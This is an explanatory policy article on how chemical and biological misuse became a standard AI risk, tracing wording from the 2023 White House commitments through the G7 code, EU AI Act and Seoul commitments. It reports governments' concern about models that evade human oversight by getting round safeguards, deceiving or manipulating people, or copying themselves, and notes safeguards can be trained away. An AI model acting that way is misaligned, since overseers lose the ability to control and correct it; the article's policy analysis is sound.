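# How chemical and biological misuse became a standard named AI risk: the Seoul commitments, the EU Code of Practice and other national frameworks

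## What does it mean to give CBRN misuse priority, and where did the practice start?

In AI policy, CBRN misuse is the risk that an AI model helps someone cause harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have named it as one of a few severe dangers that developers should look for in their most capable models, usually alongside cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. The practice developed in the United States and the United Kingdom, and similar wording has since appeared in a G7 code of conduct, the agreements of a summit in Seoul and European Union rules. The vocabulary comes partly from counter-terrorism and partly from the AI companies.

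### The terms

The acronym CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, is older than the debate about AI. A nerve agent is a chemical weapon, a deliberately spread disease is a biological one, a bomb that scatters radioactive material is a radiological one, and an atomic bomb is a nuclear one. In *Strengthening Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Security in the European Union* (2009), the European Commission was already looking back on ten to fifteen years of government programmes against terrorists who might acquire such materials.

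AI developers adopted all four CBRN domains but did not treat them alike. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023. A safety framework is a company's published account of which severe risks it tests for, at what point it acts and what it then does. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that some of the four domains would become more or less relevant for testing over time. OpenAI, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), explained that it worried most about biological and chemical threats because their material requirements are lower. Advice alone cannot supply the enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon, for example.

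Most of the concern is about non-state actors, people or groups who do not act for a government, such as terrorist organisations and lone attackers. Anthropic expected AI systems to raise the danger from these attackers first. This seems plausible, since a government with a weapons programme already employs the specialists whose advice a model would imitate, while a small group usually does not.

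The small group faces barriers to entry, the lack of knowledge, skill, materials and money that keeps most people from making such weapons. Someone who wants to make a poison but has no supplier and doesn't know how to handle the ingredients safely faces two of these barriers. A chatbot can supply knowledge directly and may help a person find materials, though it cannot supply them. For that reason, OpenAI counted information about suppliers among the kinds of help that would raise a model above its lowest risk level. It also counted tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions tend to leave out.

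Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other available means, such as web search. If a chatbot only repeats what a library book explains, the uplift is zero. The measure therefore depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Anthropic used search engines and textbooks as its baseline, including in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to a UK government request for safety policies. It deliberately left out other companies' language models, because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, which Anthropic called a "race to the bottom". A model's rating could still fall without any change in the model if defences improved or the dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. On this measure, Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its model at the time, sometimes offered information that a person could not easily find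 elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much real danger.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A company that resolves never to release a model able to guide a beginner through making a known weapon has set one. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 had four levels for CBRN, and the main difference between them is whom the model helps:

- Low: the model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines.
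- Medium: it gives people who are already experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat.
- High: it lets someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a threat, or lets an expert develop a new one.
- Critical: it lets anyone at all create a known threat, or lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without human intervention.

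OpenAI described its own estimates of these levels as speculative, which is worth remembering when similar ladders appear in more official documents.

The last term is frontier AI, and the models it covers change as AI improves. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) used it for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some narrower systems that could cause harm. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not qualify now. In July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a list of commitments by AI companies, had set a slightly higher threshold. Where its commitments concerned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among its examples of what a new model had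 to surpass.

### Named, tested for, able to stop a release

A risk can have priority in three senses, and the later texts differ in which senses apply.

The weakest form of priority is naming the risk. Governments or companies state in writing that it is a concern, but the text doesn't require developers to do anything specific, so nobody can violate it. Naming still has some effect, because officials and researchers tend to build their later work around the named risks.

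A text that requires developers to test for the risk is more demanding. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to misuse it to find out what it will do. A duty to test produces evidence but does not determine what the developer must do with it. A company could find that its model gives a novice serious help with a weapon, record the result and release the model anyway.

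In the strongest sense, giving CBRN misuse priority means that it can stop a model's release. For this, a text must set a threshold for test results and require the developer to withhold a model that exceeds it until the problem has been dealt with. Soon after the White House commitments were announced, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of the research organisation GovAI noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had promised red-teaming without explaining how the results would affect the decision to release. The text did not require anyone to brief senior managers on the findings before that decision.

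Even a risk that can stop a release seldom leads to a ban on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and used the second score to decide whether to release it. A model that scored "high" on CBRN without safeguards could still be released if they brought its score down to "medium", so preventing misuse depended heavily on how well the safeguards held up.

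These degrees of priority are also separate from legal force. A company may promise to withhold a dangerous model and later rewrite that promise, while a binding government rule may require only reporting. Company promises and binding government rules of this kind both date from 2023.

### The starting point in 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies agreed to red-team their new models with "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, including how a system could lower barriers to entry for weapons. That commitment omits nuclear risk, and the companies agreed only to test for the others.

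On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which had the force of law. It created a category of "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that poses a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model counted even if its developer had fitted it with safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained in the organisation's annotated edition of the order (CNAS, 2023) that this was because a user can train the safeguards away for a few hundred dollars.

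Under the Defense Production Act, companies building such models had to report the models' red-teaming results to the federal government. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to include the results of any tests a company had run on whether its model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. Chemical weapons do not appear in that clause. Read strictly, the clause also did not require companies to run such tests, only to report those they had run. The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10²³, a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently thought a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology.

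Another part of the order addressed CBRN threats directly, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess how AI might enable such threats and to recommend ways of overseeing the models concerned. It also directed agencies that fund life-science research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed a screening framework. This requirement controls access to materials, not AI models. The order's reporting rules gave the government access to test results but no power to block a model's release.

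President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as one of 78 measures listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The federal government still tests for CBRN misuse, by agreement with companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, evaluates companies' models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A new order, Executive Order 14409, followed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that some of its tasks resemble those of the 2023 order and that it expands voluntary oversight but does not introduce licensing.

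The Bletchley Declaration refers to biological risk only through the field of biotechnology. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to it at the summit the United Kingdom hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. The signatories wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration does not mention CBRN, chemical weapons or any other weapons. It assigns frontier developers a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, but it does not specify any testing for biological risk and is not binding.

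The first company frameworks made the strongest written commitments. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Biological weapons were its first area of evaluation, and the company undertook to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 and made CBRN one of four tracked categories, along with cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. It would release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Under both policies, CBRN misuse could stop a release. The companies wrote these rules for themselves, however, and both have since replaced them. OpenAI adopted a revised *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Anthropic has replaced its policy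 several times, most recently with version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### The texts that followed

- 30 October 2023: the G7's Hiroshima code, voluntary guidance for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, which the European Commission published as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) on the day President Biden signed his order.
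- 21 May 2024: the companies' promises at the Seoul summit, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union signed a separate Seoul Declaration that day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
- 22 May 2024: the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, listed help with building biological and chemical weapons among those risks.
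- August 2024: entry into force of the EU AI Act. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, as Wilson Sonsini, in *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), explains.
- 10 July 2025: the final EU Code of Practice, a voluntary text through which those providers can show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts prepared it, as Latham & Watkins note in *EU AI Act* (2025), and one of its three chapters covers safety and security.

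## How did a White House list of risks reach the G7 and the EU AI Act?

When the Biden administration announced the companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023, it also promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct" for AI. The G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies in which the European Union also takes part, already had a suitable project under way. Its leaders had asked their ministers in May to develop an international framework for advanced AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The code the G7 issued on 30 October repeats much of the White House text word for word, including most of its list of risks. By 21 January 2024, the G7's list had entered the draft EU AI Act, where it became part of recital 110. A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law that guides interpretation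 but creates no duty by itself.

### The three lists

The White House list covers what companies should look for when they red-team their models. The list in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is part of the first of eleven recommended actions and applies to testing in general. The final wording of the EU AI Act's list, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, describes risks that general-purpose AI models could pose.

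| Risk | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological; lower barriers to entry for weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use" | Adds nuclear and non-state actors; "design acquisition" | Keeps nuclear, omits non-state actors; "design acquisition" |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; notes defensive uses | Same, with the same note | Same, without the note |
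| Tool use | Control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | As in the G7 code |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models | As in the G7 code |
| Bias | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of law, including on privacy | Bias and discrimination |
| Democracy and rights | Absent | Disinformation, privacy, threats to democratic values and human rights | As in the G7 code |
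| Chain reaction | Absent | One event that harms up to "an entire city" | As in the G7 code |
| Misuse and loss of control in general | Absent | Absent | Present |

All three texts mention AI lowering "barriers to entry". The drafters could have chosen that phrase independently, since it is a stock term in economics. A shared punctuation mistake is better evidence of copying. The G7's drafters dropped the comma after "design", leaving "design acquisition", which has no obvious meaning, and recital 110 has the same mistake.

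The EU drafters evidently worked from the G7 code rather than directly from the White House list. They also adopted a G7 item that has no counterpart in the American text, about an event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Two sets of drafters are unlikely to have separately come up with a phrase as odd as "domain activity".

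The recital's list opens with an item from a different source: deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. The recital accurately attributes its list to "international approaches", since the list draws on more than one.

The G7 code shares much more with the White House commitments than the list of risks. Both texts call for programmes to detect insider threats "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Both suggest bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses. Both also call for hidden labels on AI-generated content that identify the model that made it, though not necessarily the user. The G7 negotiators seem to have used the American commitments as a first draft and kept the weapons item along with the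 rest. Weapons come first in the G7 list, but they already came first in the White House list, so their position doesn't show that seven governments had each assessed the danger and ranked it first.

### What the drafters changed

The G7 drafters added nuclear risks, which completed the acronym CBRN. President Biden's executive order, published the same day as the G7 code, also used all four terms, so the American government had adopted the full list by then. The drafters did not explain the addition in the code, but they may have preferred the term security officials already used.

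The change to non-state actors is harder to interpret. The G7 code refers to barriers falling "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The EU drafters removed non-state actors, the group that most worried the AI companies, but kept the words "including for", so the recital now has "including for weapons development". Read literally, this makes weapons development only one example of what people could do once the barriers fall. The drafters may have widened the wording deliberately, for instance to cover someone who releases a toxic industrial chemical without building a weapon, or the change may have been an editing accident.

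The White House and the G7 both acknowledged that offensive cyber capabilities can be useful for defence and might belong in a product, but the EU AI Act leaves this out. None of the three texts makes a similar allowance for biology or chemistry, although knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous may also help a vaccine researcher.

The G7 code expanded the last item on the White House list, bias and discrimination, into two broader items covering privacy, disinformation, human rights and democratic values. The EU drafters kept most of this, so CBRN is one of eight concerns that recital 110 attributes to international approaches, and the recital does not rank it above disinformation.

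The commitment also became weaker. In July the companies committed to giving "significant attention" to the listed risks. Organisations that follow the G7 code "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate". The recital only records that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to them, and places no obligation on anyone.

### When the passage entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023. Neither text could have been based on the White House list, which the companies did not agree to until July 2023. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a political deal in December 2023 and then settled the detailed wording. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a law firm's copy of the text as of 21 January 2024, contains the whole passage under the number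 60m.

That copy labels many passages by origin, such as "Commission Proposal" or "EP Mandate" (Parliament's position). Recital 60m has the label "GSC", which in EU documents normally stands for the General Secretariat of the Council, the staff who serve the member states' governments. Most of the surrounding recitals on general-purpose models have the same label. This fits the view that officials drafted this part of the Act late in the negotiations, but it doesn't identify who wanted CBRN in it.

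The passage contains a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, so unless the drafters had seen an advance copy, they must have completed the passage between 1 November and 21 January, a period of less than twelve weeks.

In January the recital still used the G7's wording, "devote attention". An editor later changed this to "pay attention", and changed the "degree" of a model's autonomy to its "level", but left two mistakes, "design acquisition" and a missing "which". The G7 code refers to "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery", while the recital has "the ways in vulnerability discovery".

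The EU drafters took other text from the G7 code too. The January draft's recital on protecting models from theft recommends securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and datasets" through "operational security measures for information security", and both phrases come from the code's sixth action. CBRN risk therefore entered the AI Act along with other borrowed text, much as it had entered the G7 code.

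### What shared wording can prove

Shared mistakes are good evidence that one text derives from another, and the dates show which came first. Neither is evidence of motive, and no negotiator seems to have published an account of how the list passed from one document to the next.

The European Commission took part in both the G7 talks and the final negotiations on the AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy belong to both the G7 and the EU. Officials who had just agreed on a list in one forum could therefore reuse it in the other. They may have done so because they shared the American concern about weapons, because similar rules are convenient for companies that operate on both sides of the Atlantic, or because they were short of time and already had an agreed text. The wording is consistent with all three reasons.

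The EU might have addressed CBRN risk even without the American list, and the wording cannot rule this out either. The Commission had worked on CBRN terrorism for many years before chatbots became a concern, so its officials already knew the category.

Some of the influence may also have run from the EU to the G7. The G7 code asks organisations to address "in particular systemic risks", a term that does not appear in the White House commitments but was already in EU law. A 2022 regulation on digital services, which Schönherr's copy of the draft also discusses, requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. European negotiators may have brought the term to the G7 before the EU took up the G7's list of risks, though this is a guess.

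### How a recital can affect a duty

The seven companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the G7 presented its code as guidance until governments developed "more enduring" rules. The AI Act is a regulation of this kind, but it places CBRN risk in recital 110, which by itself doesn't require anyone to test anything. The recital's effect depends on the articles it helps to interpret.

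Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the definition in full. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the many products that other companies build with it.

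CBRN misuse threatens public health and security. If only the most capable models provide real uplift, the risk is also specific to high-impact capabilities. The condition that the risk can spread across the value chain is harder to meet, because one attacker with one chatbot could cause a disaster without anything spreading from product to product. A provider might therefore argue that CBRN misuse is not legally a systemic risk, but that argument is hard to sustain because Recital 110 gives CBRN risk as an example.

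Article 51 determines which models are subject to the extra duties. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's order. The Commission can also designate a model individually. The American order used the ability to help with weapons as its first example of what made a model "dual-use", but Article 51 does not make this a separate test. A provider whose model qualifies must therefore assess systemic risks even if nobody yet suspects that the model could provide useful information about nerve agents.

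Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack. The article doesn't name CBRN risk, so the case for testing for it depends on reading the duty to assess systemic risks together with the definition of systemic risk and the recital.

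*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, should fall under the Act's strictest rules for models. Those rules apply only to general-purpose models, and the paper finds the Act ambiguous about whether biological models qualify. It cites the mention of weapons development in recital 110 as a sign that lawmakers were thinking of more than models that work with human language. This argument seems weak, because a chatbot can also help someone develop a weapon, so lawmakers could have written those words with only chatbots in mind. The recital better supports the paper's other claim, that the dangers of a model like ESM3 are of the kind the Act calls systemic.

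The recital has also influenced research. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* took some of the search terms for its literature review from the Act's examples of systemic risk, so a risk that drafters had copied into the recital in a few weeks helped determine which papers the researchers looked for.

The borrowed list can also influence the rules through Article 56(1). This requires the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches". Recital 110 uses the phrase "international approaches" to introduce the borrowed risks, so anyone drafting a code can find the risks those approaches have identified in the Act itself, with CBRN second on the list.

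The article still leaves drafters much freedom, since they can take an approach into account and then reject it. Under a recital in the January draft, the codes were also expected to help establish a classification of systemic risks, so lawmakers did not regard recital 110 as the final list. The experts who wrote the 2025 Code of Practice later specified four risks, including CBRN, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025).

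### What companies report under the G7 code

The G7 code is voluntary, but since February 2025 organisations have been able to publish reports on how they follow it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs this reporting scheme at the G7's request.

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has no question about CBRN risk. Its questions cover how an organisation classifies risks, how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development, and how it works with others on "systemic risks". It also has specific questions about harmful bias, privacy, copyright and cybersecurity, and about whether the organisation has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company could therefore answer every question in full without mentioning CBRN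 risk, the first risk on the G7's list.

Some companies brought up chemical and biological misuse anyway. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists a model's "ability to assist with cyber or chemical and biological attacks" among the risks to which the company pays particular attention. The report also describes evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities before release, and its answer on systemic risks mentions research on measuring CBRN risk.

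Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on the same day, doesn't mention CBRN. Most of its answers direct the reader to the company's online Transparency Hub. In a separate document on its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists the Hiroshima code among the related commitments and says it has set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons. Someone who read only the two companies' reports to the OECD might wrongly conclude that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, doesn't test whether its models can help with biological weapons.

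*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025 and concluded that the open-ended format made the answers hard to compare. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third of them relied heavily on links to other material. The paper's list of submissions includes five of the seven companies behind the White House commitments, but not Meta or Inflection. The other participants included Japanese telecommunications companies and a South Korean preparatory school. The form may have had no question about nerve agents because it would have made little sense for most of these other participants.

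The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of ten findings from the first 20 reports, doesn't mention CBRN either. It does note that developers of highly capable models use capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that organisations classify risks in line with frameworks such as the EU AI Act. Some companies reporting under the G7 code may therefore be classifying risks according to a law whose list of risks came largely from that code.

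Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether its answers are true. If an organisation turns out to have acted contrary to its report, the OECD may remove it from its public list.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the scheme on 28 May 2026. By then, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic and Google, which had reported in the first round, were not among them. The new version separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or only use them, so the OECD could ask frontier developers about weapons without asking schools the same question.

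## What did governments and companies agree in Seoul?

The White House commitments and the G7 code asked companies to look for weapons risks, but neither specified what test result should stop a release. Governments and companies took up that question at the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted as a follow-up to the Bletchley summit. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for "severe risks" and, in the extreme, not to develop or release models that exceeded them. The commitments did not name chemical weapons, biological weapons or CBRN risk. A day later, 27 governments and the European Union named chemical and biological weapons in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but they only planned to work on thresholds.

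The companies did not promise in Seoul to withhold any model that could help terrorists make a nerve agent. A reader who confused the two texts would think they had. The texts are easy to confuse because both concern "severe risks" and "thresholds", and the UK government described both in its closing press release.

At the summit, ten countries and the EU also signed the Seoul Declaration and a Statement of Intent on cooperation between publicly backed AI safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Technology companies separately issued the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which opens with their role in building up the AI industry and supporting social progress.

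### What the companies promised

The commitments, which the UK government published, begin with a paragraph of existing good practice. Much of it repeats what seven companies promised at the White House in July 2023, such as protecting unreleased models from insiders and encouraging outsiders to report weaknesses. All seven also signed the Seoul commitments. In 2023 they had agreed to red-team their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, among others, but the red-teaming commitment they signed in Seoul mentions only "severe and novel threats".

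Eight numbered commitments follow. Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They take into account what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work.

Commitment II requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models are to them. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations it would consider intolerable. It may define them by a model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

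The companies did not define "severe", so each has to decide which risks its thresholds will cover. A company that set thresholds only for cyberattacks would arguably satisfy the wording. When companies later published their safety frameworks, they therefore had to list the risks as well as set the thresholds.

Two clauses limit this freedom a little. Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including "as appropriate" their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. None of the original signatories has its headquarters in Britain, so the British government, which had done most to start the summits, was not the home government of any of them. Google's DeepMind laboratory is in London, but Google's home government is that of the United States.

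The thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". This is the closest the commitments come to mentioning chemical and biological weapons, which treaties ban. But a threshold is hard to derive from those treaties, because they prohibit deliberate acts by states and don't specify how much chemistry a chatbot may explain before its answers count as help with a weapon.

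Under Commitment III, companies agree to explain how they will keep risks within their thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Commitment IV covers what companies will do if those measures fail. They will continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

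On paper, this is the strongest sense of priority, in which a risk can stop a release, and it goes further than most promises about release because it also covers development. But the company sets the threshold, tests the model and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Under the text, a company whose new model exceeded its threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why and release the model, although this would be embarrassing.

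The remaining commitments are about procedure. Companies will keep improving their methods (V), assign staff and resources to the work (VI), publish how they are carrying it out (VII) and explain what part outsiders play (VIII). Commitment VII lets them withhold details that would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share these details with trusted actors such as their home governments. The exception for risk makes sense for chemical and biological weapons, because a published list of the test questions a model answered correctly might help an attacker.

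None of this is enforced by inspectors or penalties. In July 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked what the government was doing to make sure signatories honoured their commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was talking to all major developers about their frameworks, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the exchange, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

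### Who signed

TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the 16 original companies, nine of which were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the next summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. The Chinese company DeepSeek was not a signatory. As of June 2026, the UK government had recorded no new signatories since then.

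The 27 governments that signed the Ministerial Statement include all seven G7 members, along with India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier but did not sign the Seoul statement. The UK government confirmed that Chinese representatives took part in the ministers' discussions in Seoul.

China therefore joined a declaration that didn't name weapons but not the statement that did. This doesn't show that China objected to the sentence on weapons, because it is a party to the treaties the ministers cited and might equally have objected to the passages on outside testing of models or on human rights law.

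The original 16 companies came from six countries, and China was the only one of the six that did not sign the Ministerial Statement. The Chinese company Zhipu had promised to consult its home government where appropriate, but that government had not endorsed the other governments' description of what counts as a severe risk.

### How the ministers described severe risks

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with the "development, production, acquisition or use" of chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery (paragraph 1.3).

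The word "meaningfully" excludes trivial help, but the ministers gave no baseline. A government using their wording could include rival models in its baseline. Anthropic had left them out of its own, so the government would find less uplift from the same chatbot than Anthropic would.

The ministers also proposed to judge capabilities "without appropriate mitigations", meaning by what a model could do if its safeguards were missing or failed. President Biden's executive order had taken a similar approach.

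The paragraph omits nuclear and radiological weapons, although the G7 code and the executive order had both included them seven months earlier. The ministers gave no reason. They may have shared OpenAI's view that chemical and biological weapons are the greater worry. A sentence on nuclear weapons might also have been harder to agree on, because India and Israel, which both signed the statement, have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

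Paragraph 1.4 describes the other severe risk, a model that evades human oversight. It might do this by getting around its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Here the ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity", while paragraph 1.3 covers only capability. Propensity matters for this risk because a model could evade oversight without anyone asking it to, whereas in misuse the intention comes from a person, such as a terrorist using a chatbot.

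The ministers noted in paragraph 1.4 that they needed more empirical data on highly advanced AI agents, systems that act with some independence. They included no such caution in the paragraph on weapons, even though five months earlier OpenAI had called its own CBRN risk levels speculative. They may have thought the danger from weapons was better established because governments had dealt with these weapons for decades, but that experience didn't show whether chatbots made the weapons easier to build.

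The ministers' two examples of severe risks do not include cyberattacks, which come directly after weapons in both the White House and G7 lists and which many governments and companies treat as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. The examples are not a complete list, since the ministers also called for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks". But chemical and biological misuse was one of the two severe risks they named, whereas the G7 code had placed it in a longer list alongside bias and disinformation.

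### The arms-control agreements behind the wording

In the paragraph of their statement that mentions chemical and biological weapons, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, all of which are much older than the debate about AI.

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, member states may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. They also agree never to help "anyone", "in any way", to do what the treaty forbids.

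The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention does much the same for disease agents and for poisons that living things produce. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. An earlier agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had prohibited only the use of such weapons. Article IV of the convention requires each member to take any national measures necessary to prevent anyone from developing biological weapons on its territory. A government could cite this as a reason to regulate AI models that help people do so. But Article X commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and a chatbot that refused to discuss any pathogen would fit poorly with that aim.

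Both treaties mainly restrain states. The Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (UN Security Council, 2004) to deal with terrorists and traffickers. As Chatham House explains, it acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to set binding rules. Under the resolution, states must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw such activity, including attempts and assistance, and control the materials involved.

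| Text | Weapons | Activities | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical | Developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring, using; assisting anyone to do so | Binds member states |
| Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention | Biological and toxin | Developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring; assisting anyone to make or acquire them | Binds member states |
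| Resolution 1540 | Nuclear, chemical, biological; means of delivery | Developing, acquiring, manufacturing, possessing, transporting, transferring, using | Requires states to outlaw these acts by non-state actors |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Chemical, biological; means of delivery | Development, production, acquisition, use | Recognises that an AI model's help to non-state actors could pose a severe risk |

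The Seoul ministers' sentence on weapons seems to come largely from arms control, with at least part of its wording taken from Resolution 1540. The phrase "means of delivery" recurs throughout the resolution but does not appear in the White House and G7 risk lists. The ministers also left out "barriers to entry", a phrase those earlier lists share. However, some of the sentence's terms, such as "non-state actors", were already in the G7 code.

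The ministers did not adopt the resolution's definitions. The Security Council limited "means of delivery" to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry such weapons, which excludes an ordinary agricultural sprayer or a contaminated parcel. If the ministers meant the phrase this narrowly, they left out the methods a small group would be most likely to use. The everyday meaning, which covers any way of spreading a poison, suits their purpose better.

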